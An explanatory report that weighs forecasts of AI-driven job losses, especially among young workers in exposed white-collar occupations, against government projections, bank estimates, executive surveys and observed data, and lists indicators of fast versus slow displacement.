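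The BLS projections aren't good evidence against rapid displacement, because they assume that technology will progress at its historical pace. BLS acknowledges this and says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. It defends the assumption by arguing that employers usually take time to work out how to use a new technology, so occupations tend to change gradually. It adjusts for AI only where it sees convincing evidence of a change, and it doesn't try to predict recessions.

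Anthropic's economists compared the 2024–34 projections with observed exposure, their score for how much of an occupation's work people use Claude for. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure. Marketing specialists score 65%, which implies that they would grow about 4 percentage points less over ten years than an occupation with no exposure. That is much smaller than a 19% gap that opened in under four years. The projections showed no such relationship with β, the older score for what AI could do in theory.

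The link is also weak evidence that either measure is accurate. Anthropic's economists point out that the government's past forecasts for occupations got the direction right but were little better than extending earlier trends. The BLS has since published its own exposure ratings, which draw partly on Anthropic's score. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a high rating doesn't mean employment will fall. Customer service representatives and web developers both have the highest rating, yet the BLS expects customer service representative jobs to fall by 5% and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4%, according to TechInformed.

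### What banks, executives and companies expect

In June 2026, Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that generative AI could displace from 6–7% to more than 9%, or about 15 million jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). The headline replaces Goldman's "could" with "will" and leaves out the ten years over which Goldman spreads the losses.

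The new estimate assumes that for each 1% that technology adds to productivity, the rate at which jobs disappear rises by 0.5% to 0.6% over the next two years. Goldman's result therefore depends on a forecast of how much AI will raise productivity, and on AI affecting jobs the way earlier technologies did.

Fifteen million jobs over ten years is 1.5 million a year, compared with about 61 million separations a year. Goldman also expects AI to create jobs in the long run. If most displaced workers find new work within a year, Goldman expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point at its peak. That estimate counts an SDR who ends up working in a shop as having found new work.

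Executives expect even less. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. Nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or on productivity in the past three. Their employees expected a 0.5% increase in employment. A small average decline could still mean a large loss for young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7.4% of the jobs in one of ADP's payroll samples, so if the entire 0.7% cut fell on them, they would lose about 9% of their jobs.

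| Forecast | Jobs covered | Date | Expected change | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar | 2026 to 2030 | Half could go | Personal judgment |
| Anthropic's economists, 2026 | White-collar, all ages | 2030 | Down about 4%, or more than 20% at the extreme | Scenarios |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | All jobs at the executives' firms | Three years ahead | Down 0.7% | Survey |
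| Goldman, June 2026 | All US jobs | Ten years ahead | More than 9% displaced, before counting new jobs | Past effect of productivity on jobs |
| BLS, August 2026 | Sales occupations | 2035 | Down 1.4% | Past trends, with cautious adjustments |
| Straight line | Ages 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | May 2030 | 36% kept-pace gap | Extending eleven months of data |

These forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Young workers in exposed jobs held about 4% of all jobs to begin with, so a 36% gap among them would be only about 1.5% of all jobs, which would fit easily within Goldman's 9%. Amodei's forecast is harder to reconcile with the executives', because halving entry-level office jobs by 2030 would require most firms to do what very few of their leaders are planning.

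Expert panels and forecasting platforms could provide two things the table lacks, a probability for each outcome and a record of how often the forecasters have been right. The question would have to name an age group and an occupation, because national unemployment could stay at 4% while firms stopped hiring SDRs. Even an excellent forecast of unemployment would be little help to a graduate choosing a first job.

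### Checking the 2025 forecasts against their own dates

In May 2025, Amodei warned that half of entry-level office jobs could be lost within one to five years. By May 2026, the earliest date in that range, losses were nowhere near that large. In June 2026, the gap for young workers in exposed occupations was 19%, and some of it had opened before his warning. This rules out the fastest version of the forecast, but the slowest runs until May 2030.

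If the gap were growing steadily from 15% in July 2025 to 50% in May 2030, it would have reached about 22% in June 2026. The actual figure was three points lower. That is a little behind schedule, but consistent with a forecast that the losses will accelerate.

The unemployment part of Amodei's warning is much further off. He spoke of 10–20%, and the US rate was about 4% when Anthropic's economists published their exposure study in early 2026. They calculated that laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs would raise the rate to 13%. If half of the 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations lost their jobs and all of those workers became unemployed, the rate would rise by only about two points. Unemployment above 10% would therefore also require huge job losses among experienced workers, whose employment in exposed jobs has been growing.

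Altman's prediction about 95% of marketing work can't be proved wrong before roughly 2029, because he tied it to artificial general intelligence, which he expected in about five years. He conceded in May 2026 that he had been wrong so far about entry-level jobs.

A well-known study of offshoring shows how a list of vulnerable jobs can mislead. As Anthropic's economists recall, it identified about a quarter of US jobs as ones that firms could move abroad. A decade later, firms had mostly not moved them, and employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. AI may well spread faster than offshoring did, because buying software is easier than setting up a foreign office. Even so, evidence that AI could replace workers isn't enough to show that firms will replace them.

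### Signs of a fast or a slow path

These paths should become easier to tell apart over the next year or two. The thresholds in the table are rough. The first row comes from the straight-line arithmetic. At the current pace, the gap would be about 23% in June 2027, while a steady path to 50% by May 2030 would require about 27% by then.

| What to watch | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Kept-pace gap in June 2027 | 27% or more | 23% or less |
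| Separations among young workers | Rise in exposed jobs but not in others | Stay low while hiring is weak |
| AI use at firms with 250 or more employees | Passes half in early 2027 | Stalls near 40% |
| Firms reporting that AI reduced their employment | Well above 2% | Still about 2% |
| Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of jobs | Heads from 3% towards 6% | Stays near 3% |
| Firms that bought AI sales agents | Renew, and stop checking every email | Cancel, or keep checking |

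Hiring should fall first and unemployment should rise last, because firms can cancel job adverts quickly, while graduates who can't find marketing work often take other jobs. For sales development representatives (SDRs), renewals of AI agent contracts are especially useful evidence, because a firm that renews after a full year, unlike one announcing a trial, has seen whether the meetings its agent booked led to sales.

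The ratio of young sales development representatives to account executives would be the most direct sign of displacement, if ADP or an online profile company published it. Announced layoffs are a poor guide to how fast displacement is happening, because the number that employers blamed on AI fell sharply between May and October 2026 even as the models improved.
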